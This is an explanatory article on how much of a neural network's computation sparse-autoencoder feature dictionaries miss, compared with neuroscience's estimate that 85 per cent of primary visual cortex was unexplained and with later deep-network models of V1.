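# How much of a neural network's computation feature-level interpretability misses

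## What a feature dictionary is, and what it can leave out

Feature-level interpretability is an attempt to explain a neural network by breaking its internal activity into many parts, each standing for something a person can name. These parts are called features, and a set of them is called a feature dictionary. The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a network computes its output. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three feature dictionaries on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. The features they describe include one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for sarcasm and for errors in code. How much of the model's computation do these features explain?

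Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training starts, so the size does not show whether the dictionary is complete. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this setting differs from the unknown number of features the network itself uses. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their own set of features was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to test whether it captured the model's computations. Neuroscience has a precedent for such incompleteness. In 2005, after forty years of work on the neurons of the primary visual cortex, two researchers estimated that about 85 per cent of what the area does was still unexplained.

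### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called an activation. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running activation per token, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice:

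h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the width of the stream. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Apart from a rescaling step, the components change the stream only by adding to it, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this view central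 to mechanistic interpretability.

### Why single neurons make poor units

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

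The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but if n is large it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one direction also picks up a little of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. Shi and colleagues work through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, a measurement along its own direction gives t, and a measurement along either of the others gives −t/2. Discarding the negative readings recovers the active feature exactly, although three features share two dimensions. If all three are equally active, however, they cancel to zero, and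 the result is identical to an activation with no feature in it. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, which in this field means that only a few features are active at a time.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive concepts each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two unrelated concepts, even though nothing is in superposition.

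### The sparse autoencoder

A feature dictionary is a set of directions in activation space whose sparse weighted sums approximate a network's activations. Nobody has a list of the directions that a trained network uses, so researchers estimate them from recorded activations. Each learned direction is usually called a "feature" and is meant to represent one concept or one computational role. To avoid confusing these estimates with the directions the network uses, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "dictionary features" from "network features", and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents".

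The best-known kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a large one. Its encoder turns an activation x into a strength for each feature:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

The matrix E has one row per feature, and b is a list of offsets. The ReLU sets the strength to zero for every feature whose score comes out negative, which on a typical token is nearly all of them. The decoder then adds the features together in the strengths that remain:

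x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is one feature, a direction of length one, and c is a constant offset. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a large sample of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues) so as to make the following quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The reconstruction term is the squared length of the error. The sparsity term adds up the feature strengths, and raising its weight λ gives fewer or weaker features but a larger error. The columns of D must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink the strengths and lengthen the columns to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or a second language model names each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest and describing what they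 have in common.

A small example shows where the error comes from. Take activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three features:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

Suppose the rows of E are the same three directions, every offset in b is −0.2, c is zero and λ is 0.4. For the activation x = (3, 0.3), the scores are 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 for d₁, −1.56 − 0.2 = −1.76 for d₂ and −2.04 − 0.2 = −2.24 for d₃. The ReLU keeps the 2.8 and sets the other two to zero, so the reconstruction is (2.8, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.3). The squared length of the error is 0.13, about 1.4 per cent of the activation's squared length of 9.09. The loss is 0.13 + 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.25.

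The two parts of this error have different causes. The 0.2 comes from shrinkage, in which training pushes strengths below their true values because the penalty grows with strength. More recent encoders avoid it. McDougall and colleagues use the JumpReLU, a function that leaves a score unchanged above a learned threshold and sets it to zero below, and they penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength. With a JumpReLU and no offsets, the strength of d₁ in the example would be 3 and the 0.2 would disappear.

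The 0.3 would stay in the error. The dictionary could remove it, since 3.225 d₁ + 0.375 d₂ equals (3, 0.3) exactly, but the strengths in that solution add up to 3.6. Its loss is therefore 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.44, which is worse than 1.25, so the best sparse description under this loss leaves out the 0.3. We can't tell from the error alone whether the 0.3 is noise, a faint second concept or part of something for which the dictionary has no direction.

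### Transcoders

An SAE describes what is present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed it or what the network does with it next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which an experimenter has one SAE before an MLP and another after it. On one input, the experimenter finds that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates a certain feature after it. The experimenter still doesn't know whether an English surname would have activated the later feature too, or whether the later feature is always active when the Polish-surname feature is. Each input has to be tested separately, because the effect of one feature on the other passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and depends on the state of those neurons.

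A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse imitation of it. The equations look almost the same as before, but the target is the output of the MLP and no longer the input:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

ŷ = Df + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Each transcoder feature has two directions. A row of E, which lies in the space of the MLP's inputs, determines when the feature is active, and a column of D, in the space of its outputs, is what the feature adds to the stream. Since the stream is a running sum, the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to the score of feature j in a later layer comes to

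fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the earlier feature's column of D and eⱼ is the later feature's row of E. The strength fᵢ changes with the text. The product in brackets is a fixed number, which the experimenter can compute from the weights without running the model at all, and this gives the surname question a general answer.

That answer describes the transcoder, and it applies to the network only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP, as Shi and colleagues caution. It also takes the attention weights as given. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a transcoder feature is evidence that the MLP performs some computation related to a concept, but does not identify a small set of input features from which the MLP computed the result.

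Finding a concept in a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in suitable networks with random weights, the AND of every pair of inputs can be read from the activations. These networks haven't learned to use those combinations.

### Six senses of "missed"

What a dictionary misses depends on what people want from it. The most obvious loss is the activity it does not reconstruct, which was (0.2, 0.3) in the example. Researchers can sum this loss over all the tokens and layers of a real model without knowing what any feature means.

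Missing features are harder to measure. The dictionary may have no feature for a concept the network uses, or it may have one that stays at zero on some inputs where the concept is present. Some of these gaps may come from the dictionary's training objective and have little to do with the network. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One condition is that no feature is active only when another is. If a network had one direction for "dog" and another for "poodle", an optimal dictionary could not have two features that matched them, because the "poodle" feature would be active only when the "dog" feature was.

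Even a complete list of features would not show which features caused which others. Researchers map these causal links as circuits, often using cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to later layers as well as their own. A circuit can omit steps that mattered to the answer. Even a complete circuit can be wrong if the transcoders that replace parts of the network reach the right output by a different computation. Similarly, a printed table of sums and the method of carrying digits give the same answer for every sum in the table, but they differ when someone changes a digit partway through the working or asks for a sum that isn't in the table.

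A dictionary can also divide structure into the wrong pieces. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains how, using shapes and colours. A small dictionary might learn the five features circle, square, red, blue and green, so that a red circle activates two of them. A larger dictionary has room for a separate feature for each combination, so only one needs to be active. If "red" and "circle" lie at right angles and each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ for the pair but about 1.41λ for a single "red circle" feature, which reconstructs the activation equally well. Anyone who took the combined features at face value would conclude that the network has no separate notion of colour. Similarly, when a network represents a quantity along a curve, a dictionary of straight directions has to split the curve into segments.

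In the last, practical sense, a feature dictionary can leave out information that a particular task needs. Someone who wants to detect fraudulent requests from a model's activations needs the reconstruction to preserve one property, and that property may be in the small part of the activations that the reconstruction loses.

A good score in one of these respects does not imply a good score in another. A dictionary whose features are just the neurons of a layer, each included once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, reconstructs every activation perfectly but explains no more than the neurons did. A dictionary with an error of 1 per cent may have lost the one signal a decision depended on, while a much larger error may do no harm if later layers do not use the missing information. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction between claims about features. A decoder may read a feature's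 value correctly even though the directions behind it remain unidentified, and a substitute that preserves the model's behaviour need not reproduce its computation. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, comparable to test loss for ordinary networks, and reported in 2023 that they had found nothing satisfactory.

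## How 85 per cent of visual cortex came to be called unexplained

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The signals leave the retina through its ganglion cells, pass through a relay called the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) and arrive in V1. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published a description of its neurons in 1959, and over the next forty years neuroscientists came to agree fairly well on a model of what each neuron computes. Bruno Olshausen and David Field challenged that confidence with their 85 per cent estimate, in *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005). An earlier version of the article, a book chapter, had the blunter title *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*

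### The standard model of a V1 neuron

The standard model calculates a neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical pulses (spikes) it sends per second, from an image. The neuron's receptive field is a set of weights, one for each point in a small patch of the image at each moment in the recent past. The model first multiplies the light at each point by its weight and adds up the results. Light raises the sum where the weights are positive and lowers it where they are negative, and darkness does the reverse. In V1, the positive and negative regions tend to be long, narrow and side by side, so the sum is largest for a bar or edge at a particular angle.

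Suppose a patch has three vertical strips with weights −1, 2 and −1, and light is measured relative to a medium grey. A bright bar on the middle strip, (0, 1, 0), gives a weighted sum of 2. An evenly bright patch, (1, 1, 1), gives 0, and a dark bar on the middle strip, (0, −1, 0), gives −2.

Since a neuron can't fire at a negative rate, the next step sets negative sums to zero, as a ReLU does. A common version also squares the positive ones, so that the bright bar now gives 4 and the dark bar 0. The last step is normalisation, which divides the result by the activity of neighbouring neurons that look at the same part of the image. If L is a positive sum, N the neighbours' total activity and σ² a constant, the response is

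R = L² / (σ² + N)

With σ² = 1 and N = 4, the bright bar gives 4/5, or 0.8. Doubling the contrast of the whole image doubles L and quadruples both L² and N, but the response rises by less than a fifth, to 16/17, or 0.94. Real V1 neurons level off similarly at high contrast. They also respond less to their preferred pattern when an experimenter lays a second pattern over it, even one that has no effect on them when shown alone. In the model, the second pattern adds nothing to L but excites the neighbours. If it raises N from 4 to 9, the response falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The order of the steps varies between versions, and Olshausen's *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* puts normalisation before the output nonlinearity.

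About half of V1's neurons, the simple cells, fit this description at least roughly. The others, the complex cells, respond to a bar at the right angle whether it is bright or dark. The model gives a complex cell two receptive fields whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. It squares both sums and adds them, so the dark bar's −2 contributes as much as the bright bar's 2.

### Why tuning curves looked like understanding

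Physiologists traditionally found a V1 neuron to study by lowering a microelectrode into the cortex while moving bars or gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) across a screen, and stopping when a neuron responded. They then varied one property of the grating at a time, such as its angle, and plotted the neuron's firing rate against it to get a tuning curve. To estimate the receptive field, they could show white noise, in which the brightness of each point is random, and average the images that came just before the spikes. Points that don't affect the neuron average out to grey, and the rest show the receptive field's weights. This average fails for complex cells, because the bright and dark images that excite them cancel out. For these cells, researchers instead measure how the brightness of different points varies together across the images before spikes, and use this to recover the pair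 of receptive fields.

These methods agreed well with one another. A simple cell's receptive field predicts which angle, stripe width and rate of flicker the cell prefers. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar success for complex cells in cats. Receptive fields measured with natural images predicted the preferred angle for gratings to within 3.6 degrees on average. Predicted and measured tuning curves had a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means an identical shape.

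But a tuning curve shows how one neuron responds to one family of patterns, and animals seldom look at gratings. By the harder standard proposed in the 2005 review, we know what the visual system does once we can predict its responses to any stimulus, including natural ones. Few of the standard models had been tested this way.

### Total and explainable variance

The most thorough test in V1 came from Jack Gallant's laboratory. In 2004 David, Vinje and Gallant recorded from V1 neurons in monkeys while showing movies that imitated what a neuron receives as the eye moves around a still black-and-white scene. They fitted a model that could describe both simple and complex cells to each neuron, then tested it on recordings they had held back. The model predicted about 20 per cent of the total variance in the responses. Variance is the average squared distance of the response from its mean, so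 a model that always guessed the mean would score zero.

No model could have scored 100 per cent, because a neuron doesn't fire in the same way each time it receives the same movie. The total variance therefore has two parts:

total variance = explainable variance + noise variance

The explainable variance is the part that a perfect model of the neuron's response to the stimulus would predict, and its share of the total is the noise ceiling. If half the variance is noise, the ceiling is 50 per cent, and a model that predicts 20 per cent of the total has predicted 40 per cent of the explainable variance. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, measured the noise in experiments of this kind, in which animals held their gaze near a fixed point. Their slightly different model predicted about 40 per cent of the explainable variance. The 2005 review calls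 this the best estimate then available for conventional models of V1.

To find the ceiling, experimenters show the same movie many times. Averaging n repeats divides the noise variance by n and leaves the explainable variance unchanged. Suppose the explainable variance is 1 and the noise variance on a single showing is 4. A perfect model then predicts 1/5, or 20 per cent, of the variance on one showing, but 1/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the variance in the average of twenty showings. In *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) warn that a model can look good on averaged responses when it can hardly predict a single trial.

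Published figures for V1 are easy to misread because they are not all percentages of the same quantity. In the 2005 review, Gallant's section gives 20 per cent of total variance and 40 per cent of explainable variance, Olshausen's gives 30 to 40 per cent of "response variance", and the conclusion gives about 35 per cent of explainable variance. In an artificial neural network, total and explainable variance are the same, because the same input gives the same activations every time. With no noise variance, a model of the network could in principle predict everything.

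The same review reports a much higher score for the retina. Experimenters recorded from a guinea pig ganglion cell in retinal tissue kept alive in a dish, and fitted a receptive field and an output nonlinearity to 100 seconds of its responses to a randomly flickering spot. The model then predicted 81 per cent of the variance in the cell's response to a new stretch of flicker. This is total variance, but in a response averaged over twenty repeats, and the new flicker was of the same kind and contrast. Jonathan Demb, who wrote the section on the retina, expected the score to drop quickly if almost anything about the stimulus changed. So the gap between 81 and 20 per cent overstates the difference between the retina and V1, though the review does say that models do worse in the cortex. In V4, further along the visual pathway, a model from unpublished work by Gallant predicted only about 10 per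 cent of the explainable variance, but it made no attempt to capture the timing of the responses.

### The estimate and the five problems behind it

Olshausen and Field got their 85 per cent by multiplying two fractions. Olshausen's slide in *Things we know, and don't know, about biological vision* shows the calculation as a square. One side is the proportion of V1 cells that researchers have studied, about 0.4, and the other is the share of variance that models explain in those cells, 0.3 to 0.4. The product is 0.12 to 0.16, which leaves 84 to 88 per cent of the square empty.

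The 0.4 comes from "biased sampling". Olshausen estimates that electrodes miss 5 to 10 per cent of neurons because their spikes are too small to detect, another 5 to 10 per cent because they don't respond to the test patterns, and 50 to 60 per cent because they fire too rarely to be noticed. Allowing for some overlap, he calls it generous to say that 40 per cent of the population has been studied adequately.

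The largest of these losses is inferred from the brain's energy supply. Estimates of the energy each spike uses imply that cortical neurons in primates average no more than about one spike per second, yet many published recordings show higher rates even when the neuron has nothing to respond to. Olshausen illustrates the effect of missing slow cells with an exponential distribution of firing rates, in which slow cells are common and fast ones rare. If the true mean is one spike per second and an experimenter overlooks every cell slower than that, 63 per cent of the cells go unrecorded. The remaining cells average two spikes per second, so the recordings overstate the average rate of the whole population.

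The other fraction comes from tests with natural scenes, the conditions that vision evolved for, in which V1 neurons depart from the model. Olshausen and Field call this ecological deviance. For one cell that Olshausen shows, predicted and actual responses correlate at 0.362, so the model explains about 13 per cent of the variance. The form of the error troubled him more than its size. In the LGN, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing, and its errors are mostly in the size of the bursts. The V1 models missed some bursts completely and predicted others that never occurred, and he doubted that small corrections would fix this.

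The remaining three problems aren't part of the multiplication, but they give reasons to expect a poor fit. One is the choice of stimuli. If a neuron just added up the light in a patch of 8 by 8 points, 64 measurements would be enough to predict its response to every possible image. V1 neurons are nonlinear, so this shortcut doesn't work, and with 64 levels of grey the patch has 2³⁸⁴ possible images, more than 10¹⁰⁰, which is too many to test. Researchers chose bars and gratings, a tiny selection of these images, partly because of what they already believed about the cells. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) still makes this complaint, calling small sets of simple stimuli inadequate for finding the key properties of V1 responses.

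A receptive field mapped one cell at a time, on a blank background, also leaves out most of the context that affects a neuron's response. Less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input to layer 4, the layer of V1 that receives signals from the LGN, comes from the LGN. Olshausen cites experiments in which LGN input accounted for less than 35 per cent of a V1 neuron's response, and in which the ongoing activity of the surrounding population could account for 80 per cent of the variance in a single neuron's response. Stimuli outside the receptive field also matter. When Knierim and Van Essen (1992) surrounded a pattern with texture, the responses of 122 V1 cells fell by an average of 34 per cent.

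The last problem is biased theories. Olshausen argued that journals prefer a tidy story, so researchers show where a theory works and say less about where it fails. His example is the division into simple and complex cells, which may partly reflect how researchers measure them. David Tolhurst, who co-wrote the review, points out that the original definition makes the theory of simple cells impossible to disprove. It defines a simple cell as one whose responses can be predicted from a map of its receptive field, so any cell whose responses can't be predicted this way is classed as complex. Olshausen also questioned the idea that V1 neurons detect edges. Years of computer vision research had failed to find even the outline of an object with such filters.

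Olshausen wanted theories to start from the problem that vision has to solve. *What I think the other 85% is doing* sets out his own candidate, which describes an image as a sparse weighted sum of learned patterns. Its loss has the same two terms as that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). His model finds the weights by having neurons inhibit one another until the network settles, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them all in one pass.

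### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the two fractions treats every cell as contributing equally to V1's function. It also counts the unsampled 60 per cent of cells as wholly unexplained, although nobody had tested the standard model on them. If the model predicted those cells as well as the sampled ones, the unexplained share would be 60 to 70 per cent. The result also depends on the measure of variance. With David and Gallant's figure of 40 per cent of explainable variance, the product is 0.16 and the unexplained share is 84 per cent. With the earlier figure of 20 per cent of total variance, the unexplained share is 92 per cent, but this counts noise as something the model failed to explain. The 85 per cent is best read as a rough upper figure, and Olshausen and Field themselves wrote "as much as".

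Variance may not be the right thing to count, because some of what the models failed to predict was already familiar to physiologists. V1 neurons adapt to recent contrast, and stimuli outside the receptive field suppress them, but the models that produced these scores represented such effects poorly or not at all. Their errors therefore reflect both known mechanisms that the models didn't capture properly and mechanisms that nobody had discovered. Similarly, a model of the LGN can get the timing of each burst right but leave much of the variance unexplained because it gets the size wrong.

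A high score can also be misleading. Köster and Olshausen show a cell for which their best model scored 51 per cent, when the noise ceiling was 63 per cent. This is an excellent fit by the usual standards, but the model smoothed over many of the sharp, brief bursts, which they consider arguably the most important part of the response. A model can also predict well without explaining anything, and this problem grew once researchers began training deep neural networks to predict V1 responses.

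The noise ceiling excludes as noise any variation in a cell's response between repeats of the same stimulus, including variation from the ongoing activity that Olshausen lists under context. If that activity carries, say, the animal's expectations about the scene, then explainable variance leaves out part of what V1 does, and a model could reach the ceiling without capturing it. A cell's ceiling also depends on the stimulus, because the amount of noise does. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision and low noise in V1 neurons* reports recordings from inside V1 neurons in cats, where natural images that moved as if the eye were scanning them produced sparse but highly reproducible responses.

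### A less selective sample

Köster and Olshausen later tried to reduce the sampling bias. They used silicon probes with 32 recording sites, which pass through all the layers of the cortex at once, and kept the cells they found without first searching for responsive ones. They showed anaesthetised cats natural movies of 8 to 30 minutes, and also showed one 30-second clip 60 times to estimate the noise ceiling. For each of 103 cells, they fitted a linear receptive field, a complex-cell model and a more flexible nonlinear classifier, and tested how well each predicted whether the cell would fire in a given 20-millisecond window.

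A model's score for a cell is the probability that it ranks a window with a spike above a window without one, so guessing scores 0.5. The flexible classifier beat the linear model in 94 of the 103 cells, but for most cells even its score stayed close to 0.5. The proportion of cells scoring above 0.6 was 62 per cent in layer 4, 44 per cent in layers 2 and 3, 29 per cent in layer 5 and 8 per cent in layer 6. A minority of cells behaved as the standard model predicts.

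This supports the suspicion that textbooks over-represent cells that behave as the standard account describes, though the experiment has limits. The responsiveness of the cortex drifted over minutes, and about an hour separated the long movies from the repeated clip, so for some cells the fitted model exceeded the supposed ceiling on its performance. None of the models included surround effects. The researchers also kept only cells that fired more than once per second, which excludes the quiet neurons that account for most of Olshausen and Field's missing 60 per cent.

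### The disagreement in 2005

The 2005 review grew out of a symposium at that year's Society for Neuroscience meeting, and its contributors disagreed about how serious the gaps in understanding were. Tolhurst was fairly content. He cited an experiment in which Smyth and colleagues showed ferrets 500 photographs, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded the responses of simple cells. For the best-predicted cell, the predictions of a purely linear receptive field had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual responses, and the results for the other cells gave little sign that nonlinear effects changed what basically triggers a simple cell. He saw the linear model's failures as a nuisance for people who want elegant equations, and warned against confusing them with a failure to understand the visual cortex. Olshausen accepted that the linear model often conveyed the gist of these responses. But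 the photographs were still, and he thought the model's mismatch with responses to moving scenes pointed to interactions across the whole network, which no model of a single neuron would capture.

They also disagreed about method. In his section on the LGN, Valerio Mante argues for fitting models to simple stimuli first. His model adjusts a neuron's sensitivity to the local brightness and contrast, and he set nearly all of its parameters from responses to gratings. He then tested it on scenes from Disney's *Tarzan* and on film from a camera on the head of a cat walking through a forest. For this test, only the spontaneous and maximum firing rates could change, and a plain linear model had the same two free parameters. The adjustable model predicted the responses better. Because nearly all of its parameters had been set without the movies, its success was evidence that the mechanism was right.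 Fitting such a nonlinear model directly to the movies would have been very difficult.

The review compares this approach to the work of Hodgkin and Huxley, who discovered the equations of the nerve impulse by holding a cell's voltage at fixed values. Even with modern computers, they would probably not have found those equations by injecting currents that imitated natural input.

Gallant and Olshausen replied that simple stimuli work only when the experimenter already knows roughly what the neuron does. If a neuron helps to interpret whole scenes, its response to a grating may reveal nothing about its function. The movie experiments gave them some support. Receptive fields that David and colleagues had fitted to one class of stimulus predicted responses to that class better than responses to another. The timing of the stimulus made a particularly large difference, which a model with a fixed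 linear response over time couldn't account for.

Carandini and colleagues left the matter open, partly because the evidence was hard to compare. Different groups had used still photographs, cartoons or natural movies, had tried to predict responses ranging from single spikes to average rates, and had reported correlations, total variance or explainable variance. More importantly, nobody seemed to have built a model of V1 neurons that included many of the known nonlinear mechanisms and tested it on complex movies. They wrote that the field would remain open to Olshausen's criticisms until somebody did.

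## What later models of visual cortex explained

The model that Carandini and colleagues had asked for still did not exist in 2019, when Cadena, Denfield and colleagues pointed out in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* that nobody had yet turned normalisation into a model that could predict those responses. They instead fitted deep neural networks to the recordings, and the networks learned the nonlinearities from the data. Networks of this kind have since become the leading predictive models of visual cortex.

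### Deep networks on monkey V1

Cadena and colleagues recorded 262 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The animals looked at a fixed point while images flashed for 60 milliseconds each, with no gaps. The images were 1,450 photographs and four sets of artificial textures made from them. A model had to predict how many spikes a neuron fired between 40 and 100 milliseconds after each image appeared. The researchers kept the 166 neurons for which at least 15 per cent of the total variance was explainable.

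A linear receptive field with an output nonlinearity predicted 16.3 per cent of the explainable variance. A large bank of Gabor filters, which model the striped receptive fields of simple cells, predicted 45.6 per cent when combined with the squared and summed filter pairs that model complex cells. A three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, predicted 49.8 per cent after being trained only on the neural recordings.

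The best score came from VGG-19, a network that other researchers had trained to name objects in photographs. Cadena and colleagues kept its learned filters and fitted a weighted sum of one layer's activity to each neuron's responses. The fifth of its sixteen convolutional layers scored highest, at 51.6 per cent, while the first scored 31 per cent.

Most of the improvement over the linear model therefore came from the Gabor bank, which encodes what physiologists already knew about simple and complex cells. Deep networks added six percentage points and left almost half of the explainable variance unpredicted. To find out where the six points came from, Cadena and colleagues showed striped patches to the fitted models and measured their tuning. The gain was about the same for simple and complex cells, and for sharply and broadly tuned cells. The researchers suggested normalisation or sparse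 coding as the missing mechanism, but could not test either with their data.

The 40 per cent that David and Gallant reported in 2005 isn't a fair baseline for these scores, because their models had to predict a response to a movie over time, whereas Cadena and colleagues counted spikes in a single window after a still image. The newer experiment is still relevant to the old argument about stimuli. When the researchers trained a model on one class of image and tested it on another, the choice of class made almost no difference, even for textures that look more like noise than like a scene. Receptive fields transferred less well between classes of stimulus in the movie experiments, but those classes also differed in timing.

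### What the 70 per cent refers to

A much higher figure comes from a laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. In a summary of *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2024) announced models that explain "70% of neural variance in V1". The published version, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025), specifies the quantity. It is explainable variance, in mice, averaged over neurons that the researchers had selected for reliability. The score is

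share explained = 1 − (E − σ²) / (V − σ²)

where E is the model's average squared error on single trials, σ² is the noise variance and V is the total variance. A model whose only errors are noise has E = σ² and scores 1.

Like Cadena and colleagues, they included a neuron if at least 15 per cent of its variance was explainable. For a neuron exactly at this threshold, with V = 1 and σ² = 0.85, a score of 0.71 means the model predicts 0.71 × 0.15, or about 11 per cent, of the total variance on a single trial.

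The recordings were far larger than any used before for this purpose. A fluorescence microscope recorded the activity of 29,608 neurons in six mice, each shown between 32,440 and 52,868 images. Of these neurons, 14,504 passed the threshold. The best published score on an earlier set of mouse recordings, with about 5,000 training images, had been 0.44. Du and colleagues attribute their improvement mainly to the extra images and cleaner recordings, so part of the apparent failure to understand V1 was a shortage of data.

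They then removed parts of the network for as long as its score held up. Two layers did nearly as well as four, and 16 filters were enough for the first layer. The second layer had to be wide when one network served all the neurons, but it could be small when each neuron had a network of its own. These single-neuron networks are the minimodels. They share the 16 first-layer filters, and each adds a second layer with an average of 32 channels in mice and only 7 in monkeys. The monkey minimodels use the recordings of Cadena and colleagues, which makes the results easy to compare:

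| Model | Monkey V1 (166 neurons) | Mouse V1 (14,504 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field with output nonlinearity | 16% | 31% |
| Gabor filters | 46% | 21% |
| Multi-layer network | 50–56% | 73% |
| Minimodels | 56% | 71% |

All the figures are shares of explainable variance. The Gabor model does worse in the mouse partly because Du and colleagues used a weaker version. They gave each neuron one simple cell and its complex counterpart, whereas the monkey model could combine many filters.

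Olshausen and Field's multiplication leaves about 65 per cent unexplained in both animals. In the mouse, 49 per cent of the recorded neurons passed the threshold and the minimodels explained 71 per cent of their explainable variance, which gives a product of 0.35. In the monkey, the fractions are 63 and 56 per cent, and the product is again 0.35. This is a clear improvement on the earlier figure of 85 per cent unexplained, although the calculation still counts every excluded neuron as wholly unexplained. It also leaves out neurons that were never recorded. The mouse recordings reached no deeper than about a quarter of a millimetre, which excludes the deep layers where Köster and Olshausen had found the fewest predictable cells.

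Some published percentages use a different ceiling. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system that self-learns an ecologically-general representation* reports models that reach 90 per cent of "inter-animal consistency", a ceiling based on how well the responses of different mice agree. VGG16, a close relative of the network that did best on monkey V1, reached 56 per cent on the same scale. Neither number can go in the table above, because agreement between animals is a different standard from the repeatability of one neuron's response.

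### A survey of 60,000 neurons

These scores depend heavily on which neurons are selected, so it helps to know how many cells models usually leave out. The Allen Institute has counted them in mice. Saskia de Vries, Jérôme Lecoq and Michael Buice led the analysis, which covered nearly 60,000 neurons in V1 and other visual areas of the cortex. The mice were shown simple patterns, photographs and film clips.

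According to the Allen Institute's *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds* (2019), fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons responded as the textbook model describes. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably, but in more specialised ways than the classical models predict. The others, roughly 30 per cent of the sample, were active but did not respond reliably to anything on the screen.

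This is good evidence for the biased sampling that Olshausen and Field had suspected. De Vries thought that cells like those the early physiologists studied are a small fraction of the cortex, not that the physiologists had been wrong about them. The survey doesn't show how small the fraction is in other animals. The textbook model came from cats and monkeys, whose sight is sharpest at the centre of gaze in a way that a mouse's isn't. A neuron that did not respond to any stimulus in this set might also have responded to another, and the team planned to repeat the experiment with ten hours of clips from nature documentaries. Whether a mouse was running or sitting still, an obvious alternative explanation, accounted for only a small part of the variability.

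The survey is consistent with Du and colleagues' figure of 71 per cent, because a flexible network can predict the responses of a cell that fits no textbook description. Explaining the cell through the network would then require describing the network too.

### Predicting a neuron without explaining it

The VGG-based model of Cadena and colleagues has about 4.25 million fitted parameters for 166 neurons, and they concede that it lacks a concise, intuitive description. Drawing conclusions about the brain from the form of such a model is also risky. Because their best networks needed several layers, Cadena and colleagues concluded that an accurate account of V1 takes at least four nonlinear steps. Du and colleagues matched and slightly exceeded their score on the same recordings with two layers, so the need for more depth came from the networks Cadena and colleagues had tried rather than from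 V1.

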